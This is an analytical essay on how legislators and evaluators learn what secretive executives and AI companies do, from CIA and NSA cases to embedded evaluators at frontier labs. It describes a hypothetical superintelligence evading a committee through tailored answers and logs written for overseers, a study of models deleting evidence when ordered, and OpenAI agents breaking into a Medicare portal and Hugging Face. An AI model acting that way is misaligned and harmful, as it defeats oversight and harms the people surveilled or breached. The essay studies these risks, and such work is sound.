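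Other legislators gained little from this. The committee could classify its own papers, and it guarded them closely. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, yet he didn't know how many atomic weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the joint committee in 1971. The rest of Congress now relied on the joint committee's eighteen members for information, as it had once relied on the executive.

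Those members had grown close to the programme. The influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who promoted nuclear-powered ships, shocked Symington. Craig Hosmer, another member, complained in 1960 that it was unclear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Power Magazine describes staff moving from the committee to the commission and back. Even the achievements for which people praised the committee are suspicious in an overseer, because they were things the programme built rather than faults the committee found. Admirers credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine and most of the development of civilian nuclear power.

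By the 1970s, groups outside Congress and some members of the joint committee were worried about the safety of nuclear power. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Common Cause was an opponent, but the charge had some basis, since committee members shared a declared commitment to expanding nuclear power. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser biased in the same direction as the first adds nothing unless his bias is smaller. The committee had excellent information but little wish to use it against the programme. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, although *Public Law 95-110* (1977) kept the duty to inform, which was now owed to the committees that took over.

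### A British inquiry without its witnesses

After the September 2001 attacks, British intelligence officers took part in an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 interviews of detainees, most of them in American custody. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked the Prime Minister about this in January 2004 and reported on it in 2005 and 2007. Allegations continued, and former detainees sued. The government set up an independent inquiry in 2010, but police investigations prevented it from taking evidence, and ministers closed it two years later.

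According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), the committee then agreed to take over on condition that it received extra staff and all the earlier inquiry's material. It reviewed 40,000 documents and heard 50 hours of evidence. The agency heads answered its questions but hadn't been involved at the time, so in July 2016 the committee asked to question 23 officers from MI6, the foreign intelligence service. It planned a similar request to MI5, the domestic service.

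Theresa May, then Prime Minister, gave two main reasons for restricting which officers could give evidence to the committee. She was unsure whether the law would protect officers who had faced legal proceedings, and she thought it inappropriate for a parliamentary committee to take formal evidence from people who had been junior at the time. The committee replied that its governing statute already stopped others from using evidence against the witness who gave it, and that the government had originally offered it officials below the agency heads. Her conditions left the committee with four witnesses, who could not discuss particular operations or fill gaps in the timeline. The committee asked her to reconsider in March 2017, received no reply, and ended the inquiry. It published what it had in June 2018.

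From the documents alone, the committee found 232 cases in which British officers kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew of mistreatment, suspected it or, in the committee's view, should have suspected it. In three more cases the agencies paid or offered to pay towards a rendition, which here meant sending a prisoner to a country where he might be tortured. The committee found no evidence that British officers had themselves physically mistreated anyone. The agencies had called the mistreatment they heard about "isolated incidents", but the committee counted 38 reports in 2002 alone and replied that, taken together, they could not be isolated. The pattern was visible to someone who read all the files, though an officer who saw one case could have missed it.

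The committee found the agencies' motives harder to establish. It suspected that they might have turned a blind eye to protect their relationship with the United States, but found no "smoking gun" to show that this was policy. The officers it wanted to question might have been able to say whether it was. The committee also warned that formal records were missing for part of the period and called its conclusions provisional.

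Others who should have been well informed learned something too. According to The Independent's *UK tolerated 'inexcusable' treatment of detainees by US after 9/11*, Jack Straw, the minister responsible for MI6 during part of the period, told reporters that he had learned much about the agencies from the committee's work. Academics who had investigated the subject for years wrote in The Conversation's *The stain of Britain's part in torture and rendition will never wash* that British involvement was even greater than they had documented.

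### The agencies' case for secrecy

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep secrets. Their work can fail if a target learns who is watching him and how. The British committee accepts this, and removes passages from its reports when the agencies can show that publication would expose their targets, sources, methods or capabilities. Agencies also depend on foreign partners. The British agencies feared they might lose intelligence about attacks on Britain if they even complained to the Americans, and publishing what the Americans were doing would have been riskier.

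Telling fewer people makes a leak less likely. Senator Arthur Vandenberg argued in 1945 that the executive and the military would more readily trust a small committee with atomic secrets, which is close to Weber's idea of a few members sworn to confidentiality. Officials also need room to disagree in writing without expecting a hostile reader, and the CIA refused to hand over the final Panetta review for roughly this reason. The argument deserves some weight. The drafts were useful because their writers had been frank, and officials who expect the Senate to read their drafts may write less.

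A different complaint is that overseers with too much access start to manage the agency. *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a paper from the CIA's files, opposed a similar committee for intelligence. It argued that the committee would have too little legislation to occupy its staff, who would justify their jobs by constantly reviewing the agency's plans and operations. A more recent article on Just Security, a national security law website, proposes that congressional committees act more like a company's board. It notes that they already receive hundreds of reports and briefings a year and keep asking for more operational detail, but still don't feel well informed.

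Most of these arguments are much stronger against telling the public than against telling an overseer with a security clearance. The Senate staff had clearances, and Feinstein said the Panetta review was no more highly classified than the other files they were reading. The proposal for a board has a different weakness, because a board that stays out of the details has to believe the management. The surveillance court did roughly that until 2009, and its information was wrong. The proposal's author partly concedes this weakness by making the proposal conditional on trust and transparency.

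### Which overseers succeeded, and why?

| Programme | Who held the records | What broke the dependence | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIA detention | The CIA, on a network it ran | A newspaper report, then the agency's own cables and emails | 5 years to the newspaper report, 12 to the public summary |
| NSA telephone records | The NSA | A notice from the Justice Department, then a leak | Nearly 3 years for the court, 7 for the public |
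| Atomic energy | The commission and the military | A legal duty to inform and an expert staff | About 3 years before the committee used its powers fully; decades for most other legislators |
| British role in detainee mistreatment | The intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence | Press reports and lawsuits, then 40,000 documents | 14 years from the committee's first letter to its main report |

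Four famous cases can't prove much about causes. They are also a biased sample, because secret programmes that were never discovered can't be studied. Still, comparing the cases suggests several conditions that mattered.

The overseers who found the most could read original records. The Senate and British committees worked from cables, emails and memos officers had written in the course of their work, and could compare them with what the agencies later claimed. The surveillance court mainly read descriptions the government had prepared for it, and missed daily violations.

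Reading original documents takes staff and time. The British inquiry used 30,000 staff hours, or about 17 years of work for one person. Burgat, writing for the think tank R Street, argues that Congress generally has too few staff to do this and so depends on information from the agencies it monitors. Even well-staffed committees needed a reason to look, which in the CIA, NSA and British cases came from a newspaper, the Justice Department, campaigners or people bringing lawsuits.

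Who controls the place where the overseers work also matters. The CIA could remove documents and search the Senate committee's files because it ran the network. The Senate kept evidence of the Panetta review only because its staff had made paper copies and taken some away. Access and expertise are also not enough if the overseer wants the programme to succeed as much as the agency does, as with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

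Finally, an overseer needs a way to tell other people, which Wyden lacked. The Senate committee had one, but it spent four months negotiating redactions with the CIA and the White House, and 7% of the summary remained blacked out. Outsiders who rely on freedom-of-information requests can wait much longer. The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program Record Under FOIA* reports that the website asked in August 2013 for the CIA's response to the Senate study and received it in April 2025, more than ten years after the government published a version of the same document.

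## What changes when the executive commands an obedient superintelligence?

In the three intelligence cases, overseers learned the most from things the agency hadn't prepared for them, such as an officer's email, another department's notice, or a contractor's leak. An obedient superintelligence could make such evidence scarce.

A hypothetical government uses such a system for national security. Six months before an election, a parliamentary committee asks the interior minister whether anyone has used the system to watch opposition politicians. Unknown to the committee, someone has. For three months the system has combined phone locations, payments and intercepted messages from twelve opposition politicians and their staff, and it has used the results in the minister's morning briefing. The committee can question the minister or the system, read the logs, look for an insider, or look for effects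 in the outside world.

### The minister may not know

A minister questioned by a committee could lie, as ministers always could, but she could also give a false denial that she believes is true. She might read in the superintelligence's briefing that the opposition plans to delay the budget on Thursday, without learning how the system found out. Ministers have long relied on summaries, but human officials wrote them, and a committee could call those officials and ask for their sources. With a superintelligence, there may be no official between the minister and the system for the committee to call.

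An official briefed by the system could ask it about its sources, but she would have to think of the question, and she might prefer not to ask. If she ordered the system to leave sources out of her briefings, the order would look like routine editing, and she could sincerely deny knowing what they were. An oversight committee could require her to put its question to the system and report the answer under oath. She could then no longer claim ignorance, but the committee would still have only her word for what the system answered.

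The word "watch" is also open to a narrow reading. NSA staff once claimed to have thought that a court's rule covered only "archived" records. A superintelligence might work out what the twelve politicians were planning from their donors' payments and their drivers' phones, without collecting anything from the politicians themselves. The minister could then argue that this was not watching them. The committee would need to ask about inference as well as collection, and to do that it would have to know what the system can infer.

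### The system may persuade without informing

A fully obedient system will deny everything if the minister orders it to. Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models would forbid that order. A business that builds a product on Claude can have it withhold information but can't have it deceive users with false information, and Claude should admit that it has confidential instructions if a user asks. A system under similar rules could refuse to answer the committee's question but couldn't falsely answer "no", so its refusal would give the committee a hint that a fully obedient system's denial would not. The minister could weaken the hint by ordering the system to refuse all questions about surveillance, including those with innocent answers.

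It could also give each listener a different answer. The committee's chair, a former judge, might get a careful account of the legal safeguards, while an auditor gets a table of costs and a journalist gets the story of an attack the system prevented. Every answer could be true and still leave out the twelve politicians. Officials who tell different people different things tend to contradict one another, and overseers can catch them by comparing what they were told. A system that tracks every answer it has given could avoid such contradictions.

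Today's models are already good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a randomly assigned partner, and rated their agreement again. The partner was a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for comparison, an AI that discussed something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their persuader was human.

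The human persuaders had every reason to try hard. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
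| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage in the policy debates seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead vanished, though these debaters had also practised against the AI that beat them. Conversations with more checkable claims moved opinion further, and the total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things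 up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

That last result should worry a committee whose job is to notice false statements. But the participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with a stranger. Legislators have staff who can check a claim, and they would be asking whether something happened, which is a different task from deciding whether a policy is good. Some of them would start out suspicious, though suspicion may not protect them much, since AI's lead was larger among people who had disagreed with the proposal at the start. (They also had more room to move.)

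The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. A committee that votes on the afternoon of the hearing is therefore more exposed than one that takes evidence over a year, unless its members keep talking to the system. The experiments didn't test whether tailoring a message to its listener adds to the effect, so the danger of tailored answers is still a theoretical argument. The danger of sheer volume has better support, and the committee could reduce it by accepting only short written answers and taking its time over them. This would remove the advantage that the experiments measured, but the answers could still be false.

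### The logs may be unreadable, or written for the committee

Suppose the committee gets the system's logs instead. Over three months the system has searched its databases 50 million times, and 200 of those searches concerned the twelve politicians. A random sample of 10,000 entries would have about a 4% chance of including any of the 200. The Senate staff who studied the CIA got through about 150,000 pages a month. If an entry took as long to read as a page, they would need almost 28 years to read all 50 million entries.

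Searching the logs for the politicians' names would be far quicker, but it would work only if the logs contained them. The system might refer to people by number, or store information in a form no person can read.

Even if the committee can read the logs faster, it still has to trust whoever wrote them. The CIA's officers wrote their cables for one another, but an obedient system could write every entry with the committee in mind if the minister told it to. The logs would then be no more reliable than its spoken answers. The system could also delete them. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated company whose chief executive ordered them to destroy evidence of a crime. Twelve did so in at least half of the trials, and the other four never did.

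Some records lie outside the system's control. A phone company that hands over a customer's location may keep its own record of the request, and so may a bank. The committee could ask them for these records, but there would be no requests to record if the government had a permanent feed of everyone's data.

Automation could also help the committee. Human officials settle many things in unrecorded conversations, but a machine can record every instruction and every search. If someone other than the minister controlled those records, the committee might be better informed than it ever was about a human agency.

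### Nobody is left to refuse or to talk

Without a superintelligence, watching the twelve politicians might take sixty people, including analysts, technicians and the lawyers who prepare the warrants. Suppose each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks is then 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If a superintelligence does the work and only three people know, the chance falls to about 6%. The 2% is invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but a secret is much easier to keep when fewer people know it.

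Staff can also refuse orders. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that the American executive's own workforce provides much of the check on its power. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and a separate duty to obey the law, and they lack many of a president's legal protections. An obedient AI system would have no fear of prosecution and no reputation to protect after leaving government, and it could do the work of a whole bureaucracy while concealing what it had done.

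Anthropic has the same worry. In its rules for Claude, it notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help. Automation would ease what Bovens called the problem of many hands, because a committee that discovered the surveillance would have few people to suspect. But it would also remove most of the people who might have prevented the surveillance.

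But a refusal clause is a weak substitute for human staff. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, objects that a political constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document doesn't aim to do this. A government that wanted full obedience could also look for a developer willing to leave the clause out. And a system that refused to spy on the opposition might stop the minister, but the committee might not find out that she had tried.

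Human staff were never a very reliable check on abuse. For more than two years, nobody at the NSA corrected a false description of its own programme, and the CIA's interrogators kept their secret for longer. O'Keefe offers arguments but no measure of how often staff prevent abuse. Still, both the NSA programme and the destruction of the CIA tapes came to light because someone passed on what they knew.

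### Only the system can trace the effects

Surveillance can have observable effects, but the people it harms may not recognise what caused them. An opposition politician whose plans keep failing might blame bad luck or a disloyal aide, and then nobody raises the alarm.

O'Keefe imagines a system that combines information the government lawfully holds or can buy, from security-camera footage to mortgage applications, to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. It would probably uncover thousands of offences, and a malicious government could pursue its opponents' offences and ignore its allies', even though every accusation might be true. *Superintelligence and Law* explains that this would be new because governments now miss most minor offences, having too few people to look for them. AI agents could find nearly all of them, so whoever controlled the agents could choose whom to punish.

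The committee might count how many of the politicians under investigation belong to each side. Suppose the two sides hold equal numbers of seats, and 30 of the 40 politicians under investigation belong to the opposition. If each were equally likely to come from either side, 30 or more would belong to the opposition about once in 900 times. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the minister can reply that opposition politicians broke more rules. To test this, the committee would need to know what the system found out about everyone it left alone, and only the system has that information. The committee would face the same obstacle with effects that can't be counted, such as a minister always seeming well prepared for debates.

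### Why the remaining checks could fail together

Rost argues that a superintelligence would undermine the way imperfect checks make up for one another's weaknesses. He uses a central bank to show how transparency, answerability and sanction normally do this. The bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its leaders have to testify to legislators, and politicians decide who leads it next. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor, with help from their own economists, and compare inflation with the target. If her answers are poor, politicians can replace her.

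They can do so because legislators know enough to judge the bank's performance. In Rost's view, overseers couldn't judge a superintelligence this way, which would weaken all three checks at once. They couldn't make sense of what it disclosed or tell a good explanation from a bad one, so they wouldn't know when to impose a penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss a given abuse 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. If they instead all fail whenever the overseers can't judge the system, and that happens 30% of the time, all three miss it in 30% of cases. That is about eleven times as often, even though each check is as reliable as before.

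Rost thinks better technical tools could in principle fix the failure of accountability, but he suspects that the tendency of the checks to fail together is harder to fix. He considers only a single AI, and allows that several systems checking one another might change the result.

A more important limitation for the surveillance case is that in Rost's analysis the AI itself holds authority. He points out that there is no equivalent to dismissing an official when the agent isn't a person. In the surveillance case a minister holds the authority, and parliament can remove her without understanding how her system works, just as it can remove a defence minister without understanding radar.

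She also gives her orders in human language. If she told the system to find out what these twelve people were planning, any committee member who saw the order would know what was wrong with it. The committee would first have to see the order, and a law on keeping records of orders might help with that. Rost's argument therefore seems too pessimistic about specific orders like this one, because the overseers can judge them without evaluating the superintelligence. They do need proof, since the majority needed to remove the minister usually belongs to her own side.

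Obedience even gives parliament a more reliable way to limit surveillance than it has with human agencies. The NSA's analysts broke the court's rules partly because they misunderstood the rules or their own software. If a law required the minister to order the system never to gather information about legislators, an obedient superintelligence would follow that order far more consistently than human analysts would, until she withdrew it.

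### What if the order is only "protect the election"?

A minister who had to specify every step would lose most of the benefit of commanding a superintelligence, so she is more likely to give an order like "protect the election from foreign interference" and leave the rest to the system. It might detect that an opposition aide has been meeting a foreign diplomat, read the aide's messages, and then read those of the politicians he works for. The minister never ordered surveillance of the opposition, and her written order looks blameless.

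*Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the minister would keep formal authority while real authority passed to the system. The committee would then have to judge whether reading those messages was a reasonable way to protect the election. To do so, it would have to assess the system's evidence about the foreign threat, so it would face Rost's problem again. How far his argument applies to an obedient system therefore depends on how much its orders leave it to decide.

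The committee can still treat the breadth of an order as the minister's own decision. She chose to give a sweeping instruction in an election year and chose not to exclude politicians from it. Members can blame her for both without understanding what the system did, much as British ministers answer for officials they have never met. The prospect of blame gives her a reason to write narrower orders and to ask what the system is doing in her name. But members can blame her only after somebody discovers the surveillance, and the earlier obstacles all make that discovery harder.

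An explicit ban would also leave choices to the system. A ban on gathering information about legislators might or might not cover their donors, their families or a meeting one of them happened to attend. Civil servants settle such questions too, but they discuss them with lawyers and colleagues, who can object and later testify. A superintelligence could settle thousands in an afternoon, perhaps by predicting what the minister would want. If it predicted well, she could get the surveillance she wanted without giving an order that the committee could find.

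## Who tells overseers about frontier AI today?

Legislators already need to know what the most capable present-day AI systems, usually called frontier models, can do and have done, although no committee has yet had to question a minister about a superintelligence. Private companies hold most of that information, whereas in the surveillance example the executive held it. Outsiders still face much the same problem, which caused several public disputes in the second half of 2026.

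### The American government's testers

The United States government does some of its own testing through a small unit in the Commerce Department, which examines frontier models before companies release them. The Biden administration called the unit the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the centre tests today's models.

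The centre also used to publish findings. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times. Cairncross wanted security to count for more in judging models. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies, so officials could still learn of findings that the public could not see.

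The US centre for AI safety has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took charge, and his successor left within months. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre still had only an acting director and wasn't publishing.

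Critics fear the White House could tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive secrecy. Others think being closer to the president could give a neglected office more prominence and perhaps more money.

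Both may be right, because they are thinking of different audiences. A centre that reports to the White House may well keep the president better informed, which he needs to be to deal with the companies. But a senator gains nothing from this unless the White House passes the findings on. The change could therefore help the government understand AI while making it harder to hold to account.

The centre could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Those commitments may cover several years, but METR seems to have found it easier to raise money for this work than the federal government did.

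### What Congress has to go on

Without federal reports, members of Congress rely heavily on AI companies for information. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes company-sponsored briefings taking the place of the technical expertise Congress lacks. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying last year, nearly five times the testing centre's budget, although much of their lobbying was on subjects other than AI.

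Congress gets some help from fellowships that place technologists in its offices, but critics complain that these fellowships often have links to the industry. The Government Accountability Office also has a science and technology team of just over a hundred people, who must cover every other technology as well as AI. Several people have proposed new congressional bodies to provide more help.

In September, after a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning, congressional leaders sought information. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, among other things. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted Congress to meet the heads of the AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Schumer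 would have got his information from the executive and Johnson from the companies, both of which Congress was supposed to be checking. Like Wyden, senators at a classified briefing couldn't have repeated in public what they heard.

Companies also publish some information voluntarily. OpenAI has released figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposes using perplexity to set common capability thresholds, and complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If OpenAI can't tell what its rivals are doing, a congressional office with one fellow probably can't either.

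Congress may demand more information from the AI companies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate them. Committees can subpoena documents rather than rely on briefings alone, but they would still need people who could understand the documents.

### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

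In October an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about a break-in by one of the company's internal AI agents. The committee might never have heard of it if OpenAI hadn't reported it. In June the agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

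Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from government emails and text messages:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
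| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | The parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 109 |
| 23 November | A minister gives parliament almost 100 pages of messages | 157 |

The first delay happened because nobody knew about the breach until OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. It began that review after other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI then chose to wait another four weeks before telling those affected. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was partial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches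 but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

The Australian government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff there found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. They took until 15 September to confirm that the portal was vulnerable. A better reporting channel would have saved several days, but it wouldn't have shortened the 83 days before the email.

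Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's message, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company that caused the breach also raised the alarm. Self-reporting is much better than silence, but it works only for incidents that a company finds and decides to report. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no such cases involving Australian government websites, and the committee had no obvious way to test that claim.

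OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, with help from AI models. At that rate, the American testing centre's annual budget would last 20 days. Even if OpenAI had handed over everything, no parliamentary committee could have afforded to repeat the search in the same way.

Like the CIA's cables, the messages that the minister released in November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, were written by officials for one another. They show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. But they are much better evidence about the government's response than about the agent. OpenAI's assurance that the agent saw no patient records came from its own review, and the government was still investigating at the time of the hearing. The government was also considering a law requiring companies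 to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who tests a finished model shortly before release is unlikely to find a break-in that happened months earlier, during training or internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about the Hugging Face attack. It adds that some dangers depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every place where it runs its agents. Apollo evaluates AI systems and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument seems right.

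Outside testers also get very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that checks whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard in the field suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

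An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to using embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that the two companies' announcements didn't mention the possible conflict of interest. If Faculty's assessment were harsh, Accenture could lose that deal as well as the assessment work.

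METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is more generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

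Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which has the highest of three defined tiers. In the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. It compares the scheme to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. The difference matters for accountability because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't remove him. By contrast, Anthropic chose METR,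 and AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has other ties to them. It has said that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on friendly terms. It shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who used to work on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone expert enough has probably had contact with the industry.

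### Who decides what the evaluators publish?

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. The companies feared that embedded staff might carry secrets to a rival, and one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

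Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports until it had established a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for more, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

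Trade secrets make disclosure difficult because the facts that would help a competitor are often the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. Evaluators can also hold back without anyone ordering them to. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack for six days and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that, when writing and redacting their report, they had considered the risk that it would discourage companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

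A month later METR published the results of another close look at Anthropic. The subject was how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. (Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded scheme and had begun well before it.)

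METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, so the exact rate is very uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also described three unreleased models, all trained since the summer. Without METR, people outside Anthropic would have known much less about these models and the pace of progress.

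METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so overseers who read the report couldn't check most of that evidence. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because another expert who saw the same material might have read it differently.

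McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that an explanation of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence but, as with the intelligence agencies, a much weaker one against showing it to a legislative committee in confidence. Because there is a reasonable argument for the redactions, readers also can't treat them as a bad sign.

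METR used its freedom to disagree when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A legislator who read only Anthropic's report would have missed that disagreement.

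### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will explain things to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She explained that she had once needed access to the inbox for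 work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove her access. In a joint letter, the three warned that their dismissals were frightening former colleagues into silence.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust. It said the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the recommendations in the letter. In the statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

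Outsiders can't tell who is right from what either side has published. OpenAI keeps the results of its investigation private as a personnel matter, and the researchers say they never received the details. Their warning doesn't depend on who is right, because an employee who doesn't know why three colleagues were dismissed may say less to the next evaluator.

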